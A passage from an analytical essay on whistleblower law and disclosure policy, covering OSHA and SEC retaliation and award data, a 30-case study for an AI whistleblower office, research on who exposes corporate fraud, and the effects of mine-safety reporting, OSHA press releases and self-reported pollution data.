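Section 806 protects an employee who informs a supervisor or an agency, but it does not require either of them to reply. The European directive sets deadlines for acknowledgement and feedback, so a whistleblower at least knows when she has waited long enough. Besides the cases of imminent danger and official inaction mentioned earlier, she can go public if she reasonably believes that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or that someone may destroy the evidence.

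Like the American law, the directive requires only a reasonable belief, here that the information was true when the whistleblower reported it. It also prevents employers from removing these rights by contract. Its main limit is that it covers only reports about breaches of EU law, though member states may extend the protection to other reports. It also leaves compensation and the deadline for bringing a claim largely to national law, so employees with the same facts may fare differently in different member states.

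### How claimants fare

OSHA's figures give a partial picture of how the American system works. The number of Sarbanes-Oxley cases it completed fell from 163 in fiscal year 2018 to 114 in 2023, while its total for all the whistleblower laws it enforces rose from 2,924 to 3,649. In 2023, the most recent year in OSHA's *Data and Statistics*, the agency opened 106 cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and 2,309 under the workplace safety law.

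About a hundred claims a year is few for a law that covers every publicly traded company in the country. Retaliation over fraud reports may be uncommon, or employees may stay silent, miss the deadline or settle privately. The counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Older figures show that most whistleblower complaints to OSHA ended in dismissal or withdrawal. The Labor Department's inspector general audited a year of cases, up to October 2009, brought under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws. OSHA found merit in 2 percent of them, and 77 percent were dismissed or withdrawn, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. In the 2012 fiscal year, OSHA dismissed 1,665 complaints under all its whistleblower laws, employees withdrew 565, and 405 were settled, according to ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013).

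These numbers may understate how many complaints were valid. The same audit found that about 80 percent of the investigations failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements, and dismissals after poor investigations are weak evidence of whether the employer retaliated. A settlement may also be a good result for the employee, though it produces no public finding. Some employees take their cases to court before OSHA has decided, so OSHA's counts of merit findings leave out their wins and losses.

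Some employees do win. According to EHS Daily Advisor, OSHA ordered ExxonMobil to reinstate two employees the company had fired on suspicion of leaking information to the *Wall Street Journal*. OSHA also ordered Wells Fargo to pay one whistleblower $22 million.

The agency's resources also affect these results. Bloomberg Law once obtained data showing that complaints had risen over five years while the number of investigators fell and employees waited longer for decisions. According to an analysis on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, a more recent proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave OSHA with 76 full-time whistleblower staff to handle retaliation claims under the workplace safety law, about two-thirds of the current number. Claims like Murray's would presumably go to staff elsewhere in the department.

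### Motives, channels and careers in thirty cases

Complaint figures leave out people who never filed, and they don't show what happened to anyone's career. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied individual histories, drawing 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on most cases and used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields for each.

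The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence (20 percent) and energy (17 percent). About three-quarters took place in the United States. Fraud was the most common wrongdoing (23 percent), followed by safety violations (20 percent). Many of the results are ranges because some facts were missing. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of five was unknown, so the share lies between 50 and 67 percent.

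At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly four in five of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one to somebody outside it. Beri and Baker note that Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same shift from internal to external reporting in a 2019 study of British whistleblowers. The rule in *Digital Realty* therefore seems badly suited to how people behave, since an employer may fire a whistleblower after her internal report and before she has thought of going to a regulator.

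Moral motives appeared in 26 of the 30 cases, and the evidence was unclear in the other four. At least a third of the people also seemed to hold a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. Beri and Baker reject the suggestion that the moral motives are just good publicity, because they compared several accounts of each case and left a field blank when the evidence was thin. Some doubt is still reasonable, since much of the evidence comes from people explaining their own conduct after it had made them well known. The financial figure is also hard to interpret, because only four people used a legal process that could have paid them.

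The reasons people held back were harder to establish. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43 percent of cases, social pressure in at least 47 percent, and doubt that anybody would act on the report in at least 40 percent. This doubt matters for the design of the law because a ban on retaliation does nothing to relieve it.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 percent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 percent), and four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent, made little or no difference to 23 to 40 percent and helped 17 to 30 percent. Those it helped include Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement of a pollution case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. She never worked for the company, so her experience is weak evidence of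 an engineer's prospects after reporting her own employer.

Whistleblowing can harm a person's health as well as their career. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello of 26 people who had brought fraud cases against pharmaceutical companies. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. Back pay does not compensate for most of this harm, and neither does reinstatement if the rest of the industry later refuses to hire the person.

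These percentages don't measure a typical employee's risk because, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, they sampled only people whose reports succeeded and became famous. Such a sample would rarely include employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the fault, which suggests that the true rate of retaliation is lower. But it would also leave out employees whose employers silenced them quickly, which suggests that the rate is higher. Selecting famous cases probably distorts the figure for anonymity most. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become well known.

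The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were drawn at random from all whistleblowers, a figure of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Without a matched group of colleagues who stayed silent, nobody can say how many of the damaged careers would have faltered anyway.

### Ten recommendations for a whistleblower office

Beri and Baker wrote their study to help governments design an office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies. Their ten recommendations draw on the 30 cases, economic theory and the experience of existing offices.

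| Recommendation | Support in the thirty cases |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the resulting sanction | Eight had a financial motive, though only four used a process that could have paid them |
| 2. Set sanctions high enough to offset the gain from breaking the law | None; the argument comes from economic theory |
| 3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively | At least 17 suffered retaliation |
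| 4. Offer witness protection where there are threats of violence | Four received death threats |
| 5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform | Little; only four sought anonymity |
| 6. Use cybersecurity measures to protect whistleblowers' identities | None directly |
| 7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips | At least 12 doubted that anyone would act |
| 8. Publicise the office through press releases and mandatory training | None directly; similar offices in finance had slow starts |
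| 9. Build trust, for instance through endorsements by officials and industry leaders | The same 12 doubters |
| 10. Include a body that advises potential whistleblowers | A general impression that many were highly distressed |

The case for awards rests mainly on outside evidence, which is best discussed with the record of the financial programmes. Beri and Baker accept that experiments conflict on whether money weakens moral motives, but judge that the benefits of awards outweigh the drawbacks. They also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers, who might know about breaches of export controls on AI chips.

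Proactive enforcement, in which an agency investigates a suspicious dismissal without waiting for the employee to sue, would address the delay in Murray's case most directly. But it would need more investigators, and OSHA has struggled to properly investigate even the complaints that employees bring to it.

The advice body would help at an earlier stage. Before she speaks, an employee usually has to guess whether the law would consider her belief reasonable. Beri and Baker expect that judgment to be especially hard in AI, where a developer may not be able to tell before release whether a system is high-risk. Under their proposal, she could ask the advice body whether she has reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

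## Do whistleblowers uncover and deter fraud in finance?

The argument for paying whistleblowers, which Beri and Baker list first, rests mainly on experience with fraud. Fraud is easier to study than industrial accidents because it happens often enough to count and usually involves a sum of money. There is fairly good evidence that insiders uncover fraud, but deterrence is much harder to measure because nobody can count the frauds that executives decided not to commit.

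### The SEC's award programme

In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress created the SEC's whistleblower awards, which pay 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. To qualify, a whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to a successful enforcement action. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the awards come from a fund financed entirely by sanctions on people and companies that broke securities law.

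Each of these conditions excludes some people. An employee who speaks up only after the SEC has questioned her on the subject has not volunteered. A true tip earns nothing if the investigators never used it. Because the award is a share of the money collected, even a valuable tip earns nothing if no money is collected. In September 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved its staff a great deal of time, but it made no payment because it had not collected anything.

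Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent of the money collected if that comes to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against her. If the SEC collects $10 million, she can therefore expect $3 million. For larger awards, the SEC weighs how important her information was, how much she helped, and whether she used her company's internal reporting system. It can reduce the award if she unreasonably delayed reporting, took part in the misconduct, or interfered with the internal system.

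Whistleblowers get credit for reporting internally, but under the *Digital Realty* ruling, Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not protect an employee who has told only her company.

An award also does little for someone who has signed away the right to speak. SEC Rule 21F-17 therefore forbids any step "to impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as such a step. The rule can apply before an employer has punished anyone, unlike a retaliation claim. (OpenAI's agreements with its staff later became the subject of a complaint to the SEC.)

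A rule like this depends on enforcement. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC brought a record 11 actions under it, twice as many as the year before, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. They included settlements with seven public companies over employment, separation and other agreements. But Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* notes that the following year's results included no cases about whistleblower rules.

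### Tips, awards and enforcement since 2023

The programme's recent figures come from the SEC's reports, Mondaq and the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Tips from the same two people | Total awards | All SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
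| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | – | $158 million | 348 |

Two people account for much of the apparent growth in tips. Excluding their tips, the total was about 11,400 in 2023, 11,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure suggests that tips rose by more than a third that year, after Mondaq had concluded from the figures up to 2024 that the number had levelled off.

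Awards have moved differently. The SEC paid 65 people in 2026, compared with 48 in 2025 and 47 in 2024 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become stingier. The annual totals are weak evidence either way, because a few large awards can dominate them. In 2025 one group of joint whistleblowers shared about $12 million, a fifth of the year's total. The SEC also pays awards only after it has finished a case and reviewed the claims, so a year's payments are a poor measure of how it is treating that year's tips.

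The fall in enforcement may matter more for future whistleblowers. In 2026 the SEC brought 56 percent fewer actions than in 2023 and ordered about $860 million in monetary relief, not counting sums that defendants had already paid in other proceedings. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and the SEC collected all the money, awards at the maximum rate would total about $258 million, less than half of what the SEC paid whistleblowers in 2023. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, says such totals are not the most telling measure of its work, and the agency says it brought fewer cases because it chose to focus on serious violations.

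### Who brought large frauds to light

A count of awards cannot show how many frauds would have stayed hidden without whistleblowers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, approached the question from the other end. They collected large frauds that had become public and traced each one back to whoever first exposed it. (The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2010.)

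They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had brought against companies between 1996 and 2004. Lawyers in the United States file such suits after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so few important frauds should be missing. To remove weak claims, they kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Further exclusions left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. None had reached a verdict, so these are alleged frauds.

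For each case they read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the process that exposed the fraud, who was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. They credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it. As a check, they looked at share prices around the date of each exposure and found that prices fell by an average of 20 percent within two days, which suggests that they had usually picked the right event.

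In some cases the company revealed the fraud itself, typically after a change of management or a financial crisis. Somebody else exposed the remaining 152 frauds.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
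| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Shareholders' law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, but only about four more than short sellers, and outsiders together exposed most of the frauds. The employees' share may be too low, because a fraud counts as a journalist's discovery even if an employee secretly tipped off the newspaper. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines, the journalists' share rose to almost a quarter, while the auditors' fell to 7 percent and the SEC's to 6 percent.

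The SEC and the auditors have a formal duty to watch over company accounts, yet together they exposed about as many of the 152 frauds as employees did. Part of the explanation is that an employee may learn of a fraud simply by doing her job, while an official has to search thousands of companies for it. In the statistical analysis, lack of direct access to information made a potential detector 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. This effect disappeared when the analysis gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because outsiders find a very large fraud worth the expense of investigating.

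Auditors see a company's books every year, so lack of access can't explain their poor record. They do have a financial reason to keep quiet. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15 percent when someone else exposed the fraud and 5 percent among large companies in general. Auditors who spoke up also didn't win significantly more new clients.

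### Did the chance of a reward bring employees forward?

The SEC's programme did not exist in the years that Dyck and colleagues studied, but whistleblowers could already earn rewards under the federal False Claims Act. The Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government bring a lawsuit and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such suits are much more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, than in most other industries.

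Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent of those in all other industries. These percentages are consistent with 9 of 22 health-care frauds and 18 of 130 others. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but with so few health-care cases, the 41 percent figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Dyck and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap:

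- Staff in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing. But employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to expose fraud.
- Health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees can see what executives are doing. Employees did expose fraud less often in industries with more layers, but taking this into account barely changed the result for health care.
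- The prospect of money might have produced more false accusations. But a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits was frivolous in health care than elsewhere.

This makes money a plausible but unproven explanation, because health care differs from other industries in ways that a few control variables cannot capture. For example, a billing clerk who sees claims for treatments that never took place has simpler evidence than an employee who suspects her company has overvalued a complex security.

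The evidence also applies less directly to the SEC's programme, because the SEC decides whether to pursue a tip, while a whistleblower under the False Claims Act can sue on her own. The rewards could also be very large. Three cases in the sample had already been settled, paying the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waits of five to ten years.

Outside the False Claims Act, employees had few ways to get paid for reporting fraud. Dyck and colleagues retell the *Wall Street Journal*'s story of Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy. He tried to profit by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised this broke the rules on insider trading. A short seller took his information and paid him nothing. A lawyer for shareholders gave him a small consulting contract, a newspaper refused to pay him, and the government would not hire him as a consultant.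 Since 2010, someone in his position has been able to apply to the SEC for a reward.

Protecting whistleblowers without paying them did less in this sample. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds exposed before and after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley protection for employees had any effect. Over the same period, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent, and the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. They link the auditors' increase to an October 2002 auditing standard that gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud.

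That comparison is suggestive evidence on whether to protect whistleblowers or impose a duty to look for fraud, but it has no control group. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms, had also just collapsed after the Enron scandal, which might have made auditors more careful regardless of what the standard required. And the sample ends in 2004, so employees had less than two and a half years to learn about their new rights.

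### An employee's calculation

Employees suffered most from speaking up. In more than a third of the 27 cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower concealed their identity. Of those whose names came out, 82 percent said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. This share is larger than in Beri and Baker's thirty cases, but it relies on the whistleblowers' own allegations and includes changes of duties.

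Journalists did better. Of 17 who exposed a fraud, 18 percent had been promoted a year later and none had been demoted. Among colleagues in similar jobs, 10 percent had been promoted and 12 percent had been demoted.

A hypothetical accountant has found a fraud at her company. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that reporting it will end her career, which would cost her $1.5 million in future earnings, so her expected loss is $900,000. If the SEC collects $20 million, her award will be between $2 million and $6 million. On financial grounds alone, she should report the fraud if her chance of receiving an award is above 15 percent for a $6 million award, or above 45 percent for a $2 million award.

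She would have trouble estimating that chance. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC paid 48 people and denied claims by 275, so about one in seven claimants received an award. Some of the rejected claims were hopeless, and a person with good documents should do much better than average. But these figures cover only people who applied for an award after a case had succeeded, so they exclude everyone whose tip didn't lead to a successful case.

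Many employees report for moral reasons, as Beri and Baker found, and never make this calculation. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, about a third of the named employees seem to have wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud themselves. Nearly a third were also involved in wrongful dismissal lawsuits, and it is unclear whether the company had fired them for complaining internally or they exposed the fraud out of anger at losing their jobs.

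### False reports and late reports

Critics of awards worry that money will attract false accusations. The SEC pays only when a tip leads to a penalty, which gives some protection. But sending a tip takes little effort or money, and agency staff still have to handle the false ones. The evidence from health care is only partly reassuring, because it concerns lawsuits, which are much more expensive to bring than a tip is to send.

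Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in fiscal year 2025. Mondaq describes them as having found a way to spam the system, which diverts staff from real frauds. The SEC can permanently bar a person who submits three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people that year. However, that power covers only claims for awards, so it doesn't apply to someone who floods the agency with tips but never applies for money.

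Artificial intelligence may soon make tips even easier to produce. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers said the technology was leading to a surge of tips, some of which might eventually produce compelling cases. The SEC received slightly fewer tips in 2026 than in 2025, so its figures do not yet show a surge.

The agency's capacity was already stretched. According to Orrick (2026), it received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, nearly 19 percent more than in 2024. That year it brought 456 enforcement actions and closed another 1,095 matters without one, or about three completed matters for every hundred reports. This ratio is rough, because some matters began in earlier years and others did not begin with a tip. Still, it shows how much sorting the staff must do and how easily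 they could discard a good tip.

Awards may also encourage employees to delay reporting, because an award is a share of the sanction and the sanction tends to grow with the fraud. Suppose an employee could report a fraud today and receive 30 percent of a $5 million penalty, or $1.5 million. If she waited two years, the penalty would be $20 million. The SEC could cut her award for waiting, but only to the 10 percent minimum that Congress set, which would still give her $2 million.

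If she waits, a colleague or the SEC's own investigators may uncover the fraud first, and she would lose the award. If the chance of that over those two years is more than 25 percent, her expected gain from waiting drops below $1.5 million and she should report now. Awards therefore discourage delay more when several people know about the fraud than when only one does.

The $1 million threshold creates a similar incentive. An employee who reports a fraud early, when the penalty would be $800,000, gets no award. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal year 2025, up from three the year before, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The increase could mean that more people are waiting or that the SEC is less tolerant of delay.

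It is harder to decide whether to pay whistleblowers who took part in the fraud, since accomplices often have the best evidence. The SEC compromises by paying them less. In 2025, it reduced four awards because the whistleblower had participated in the misconduct or profited from it. A complete ban on paying accomplices would avoid rewarding wrongdoers, but conspirators would have less reason to fear that one of them would report the others.

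### Uncovering fraud and deterring it

A report can limit harm without deterring anyone. In one of the cases the SEC describes from fiscal year 2025, a whistleblower received about $2 million for information that caused it to open an investigation and alerted it to an investment fraud that might still be going on. Stopping such a fraud protects the next investor, even though it has already cost others their money. (The SEC chose this example for its own report, and how often tips arrive in time to do this is another matter.)

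Deterrence means that a fraud never starts. Dyck and colleagues say their data cannot measure deterrence because the data include only frauds that somebody exposed. The data omit frauds that nobody caught, frauds that companies corrected early and quietly, and frauds that executives considered but abandoned.

The number of frauds detected can be a misleading measure of deterrence. Suppose executives at 100 companies are tempted to falsify their accounts. With a 20 percent chance of exposure, all of them do it and 20 are caught. An award programme then raises the chance of exposure to 40 percent, which deters half of them, and 20 of the remaining 50 are caught. Fraud has halved, but the number of frauds detected has not changed.

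To see the difference, a researcher needs a measure of misconduct that does not depend on anyone reporting it, such as unusual patterns in published accounts, and a comparison group of similar companies whose risk of exposure did not change. Without that group, a recession, a new accounting rule or a wave of scandals could explain any fall in fraud. Companies that have just faced a whistleblower are especially hard to study because they may behave better afterwards for several reasons at once, such as new managers, a fine or a more suspicious auditor.

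Shavell's reasoning about expected penalties at least identifies what deterrence requires, once it includes the agency that receives the report. The chance of punishment is then the chance that an insider reports the fraud multiplied by the chance that the agency acts on the report. If those chances are 30 and 50 percent and the penalty is $40 million, the expected penalty is $6 million. Doubling the chance of a report to 60 percent raises it to $12 million. But if the agency then acts on only 25 percent of reports, the expected penalty falls back to $6 million and the extra reporting adds no deterrence.

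Something like this may have happened at the SEC since 2023, as tips increased and enforcement actions fell by more than half. Whether it did depends on which cases the agency dropped. If they mostly involved minor violations, as its leadership suggests, executives considering serious fraud may face as much risk as before.

### From fraud to accidents

The best lesson for high-risk industries is that engineers and technicians learn about hazards through their ordinary work, with little or no extra effort, just as accountants learn about fraud. Discoveries of hazards and fraud sometimes overlap. Dyck and colleagues cite the power company Northeast Utilities as an example of how an employee trying to maintain safety standards may discover misconduct by management. At Schein Pharmaceutical, an industry regulator uncovered securities fraud while using powers unrelated to finance.

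The harm that whistleblowers suffer in finance would probably carry over to technology too, since an employer can fire an engineer as easily as an accountant. Officials would probably also receive more reports than they can handle, and this problem might well be worse in a technical field, where they need specialised knowledge to tell a dangerous fault from a harmless one.

Awards carry over less well to high-risk technology. Someone who commits fraud usually knows it, and there are often documents to prove it. But a hazard may result from an honest mistake that no one in the company has noticed, so no one can be paid to report it. An engineer who finds the hazard may be able to show only that an accident has become more likely, which may not lead to a penalty from which to pay an award. The incentive to delay reporting is also more troubling than in finance, where delay lets investors lose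 more money, because people may die while an engineer waits for a hazard to become a punishable violation.

Money can also repair some of the harm from fraud. The SEC returned about $262 million to harmed investors in fiscal year 2025, Orrick reports. Payment could not undo the deaths of the two workers at the solvent plant, so exposing a problem after the harm is done is less useful there than in finance.

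## Do disclosure mandates make companies safer?

Reporting a hazard does not remove it. A company that tells a regulator about a sticking valve still has the valve, and the danger falls only if the report leads somebody to fix it. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, treat disclosure as a chain of events that ends in changed behaviour. For a hazard, the chain has five links:

1. The company measures the hazard.
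2. It reports the result truthfully.
3. Somebody reads the report.
4. The reader reacts in a way that matters to the company.
5. The company changes what it does.

A disclosure mandate makes companies safer only if all five links in the chain hold. If each link held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Improving a link that already works does little if another one fails, so a more detailed reporting form doesn't help if nobody reads the reports.

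The Transparency Policy Project, whose leaders wrote the book, stresses the later links, holding that disclosure works only when the new information becomes part of how readers and companies routinely make decisions. This often doesn't happen. The book examined eighteen American and international policies. The Ash Center's *Full Disclosure* (2009), a short summary from Harvard, reports that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

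### Mine-safety records in financial reports

A rule for American mines gives unusually clear evidence on the last three links, because it changed who was likely to see the information but not the information itself.

In April 2010 an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act, which also created the SEC's whistleblower awards. The act required companies registered with the SEC to list their mines' severe safety violations, proposed penalties, related legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual financial reports. If a federal inspector found an imminent danger, the company also had to announce it in a separate filing within four business days.

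Since 2000, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had already been publishing violations and injuries at every mine on its public website, usually within a day of an inspection, which was faster than the newly required filings. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary rather than its parent company. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, owned mines through a power company that belonged to another of its businesses.

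Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this duplication to isolate the effect of wider publicity. The figures below come from an earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), which compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to file the new reports with 23,533 mines whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. The same agency inspected both groups. For example, if violations had fallen by 16 percent at mines whose owners had to file and by 5 percent at the others, the method would attribute roughly the 11-point difference to the new reports.

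Violations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent more at the mines covered by the rule, and injuries fell by 13 percent more. At a mine with 100 full-time workers and three injuries a year, a 13 percent reduction would prevent about one injury every two and a half years.

The fall in recorded violations seems to reflect safer mines rather than more lenient inspectors. Inspectors may hesitate to call a violation severe if they know it will appear in a financial report. Restaurant hygiene inspectors did something similar when grades became public, awarding more scores just above the cutoff for a better grade. But if mine inspectors had been downgrading violations, the number of minor ones should have risen, and Christensen and colleagues found no such rise. The fall in injuries also points to a real improvement. Mines report injuries themselves and could hide some, but the new rule gave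 them little extra reason to do so because the financial reports had to list deaths, not lesser injuries.

The disaster may also have frightened large public companies more than other mine owners, so they might have improved without the rule. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mining law that followed two fatal accidents and applied to all mines. Public companies and other owners responded to it in the same way. Their injury and violation rates had also moved together in the decade before 2010. Neither check can rule out a cause specific to 2010, but together they make one less likely.

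Coal mines covered by the rule became safer but produced less per hour of work, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue, or $900,000 a year for a mine with sales of $100 million. (The paper's abstract instead gives 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity, which would be a smaller cost, since wages are only part of what a mine spends.) Whether the added safety was worth this cost depends on how severe the prevented injuries were. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives some reason to doubt that it was. It examined mines in states where a disaster had recently happened and estimated that lost output in the second year cost 2.5 times as much as the extra safety was worth. However, those mines were reacting to a nearby disaster and their output fell by 11 percent, so the result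 may not apply to a milder change.

Financial pressure seems to be part of the reason that republishing safety information that was already public makes mines safer. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent around an imminent-danger filing. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $41 million from one filing, compared with the $152 million in fines that the mine agency imposed on the entire industry in 2011. Mutual funds also sold shares, and their holdings fell more than twice as much after a filing as when the order appeared only on the agency's website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Funds that promise socially responsible investment reacted most strongly.

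Executives may also have paid more attention because they now had to certify the safety record along with the accounts every quarter. They also could not omit violations they judged too small to interest investors, although securities law usually allows this.

### Press releases about workplace violations

OSHA, which handles retaliation claims, also inspects workplaces for hazards, but in 2016 federal and state inspectors together reached less than 1 percent of about 8 million workplaces. To increase the effect of each inspection, OSHA began in May 2009 to issue a press release whenever the resulting penalties passed a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. David Michaels, who later ran the agency, hoped the press releases would educate and deter other companies in the same industry and area, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety*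 (2020).

The cutoff created something close to an experiment. A factory with penalties of $41,000 is probably no more dangerous than one with penalties of $39,000, but OSHA issues a press release only about the first. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened afterwards at workplaces near each kind of factory. The comparison depends on OSHA having kept the cutoff secret, since a company that knew about it would have bargained hard to get its penalties below $40,000.

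According to Johnson's 2017 draft, an OSHA press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73 percent. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also became less frequent, so the improvement went beyond paperwork. By comparison, an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28 to 48 percent. The effect of a press release weakened with distance, but workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them, according to Johnson's 2022 slides.

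The best-known estimate from this research, that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections, is less solid than the other findings. The 2017 draft, using conservative assumptions, put the figure at "at least 40". Both numbers are large, but the fivefold difference shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about how far the news spreads and what an ordinary inspection achieves.

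The releases improved compliance substantially where labour unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but not at all where unions were weak. Johnson infers that employers were trying to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Effects were also larger in places with robust local newspapers. Without a local newspaper, a release lacks readers, and workers without bargaining power can't do much about what they read. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that both unions and local newspapers have been in decline, which may make future press releases less effective.

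Under OSHA's policy, government inspectors found the violations and government staff wrote the press releases, so the policy did not rely on companies to assess themselves accurately or report honestly. It was therefore not a disclosure mandate in the usual sense, and its results show how much publicity can do once the facts are established.

### Self-reported pollution

Companies have to establish the facts they report to the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of chemical releases that Congress created after the Bhopal accident. More than 21,000 industrial facilities report to it each year. The law lets them estimate their releases instead of measuring them.

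Reported releases to the air fell substantially, and supporters of disclosure often cite this as one of its great successes. But plants can report lower releases either by emitting less or by using a more favourable estimate.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the plants' reports with chemical concentrations measured by Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitors. The large drops that companies reported did not always match reductions in the air. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the inventory alone, but it does not prove that companies lied. Monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from plants too small to report, so a factory could halve its emissions while the concentration nearby hardly changed.

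Marchi and Hamilton also applied Benford's law, which auditors use to look for invented figures. In many large collections of real quantities, small first digits are more common than large ones. Under the law, the expected share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 percent should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow the pattern and the companies' reports do not, something is probably wrong with the reports.

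The Benford test can expose guesswork and fabrication but not uniform underestimation. Multiplying every number by the same amount preserves Benford's pattern, so if all plants reported exactly half of what they released, their figures would still pass. The comparison with monitors therefore matters more.

Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same digit test to lead emissions reports and concluded that the reports had become more reliable over time, a result they describe as a puzzle.

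Some errors make a company look worse than it is. Reporters at ProPublica once found figures in the inventory that suggested blatant pollution and severe health risks. Anybody could have seen the numbers on the EPA's website, but there had been no public outcry or enforcement. As the reporters prepared to investigate, they discovered that the figures were false. A company had no reason to exaggerate its own pollution, so the figures were most likely a mistake. It is more troubling that nobody with the power to act seems to have noticed them. If the numbers had been true, people would have been breathing the chemicals while the disclosure led to no action.

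The EPA does look for errors. *TRI Data Quality*, a 2017 page on its website, lists some of the warning signs its staff checked for, such as a large change from one year to the next, a figure that stayed the same for more than two years, or amounts that differed significantly from those the same plant had reported to another EPA programme. These checks are sensible ways to catch a misplaced decimal point, but a consistent underestimate would pass most of them.

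### Risk warnings to investors

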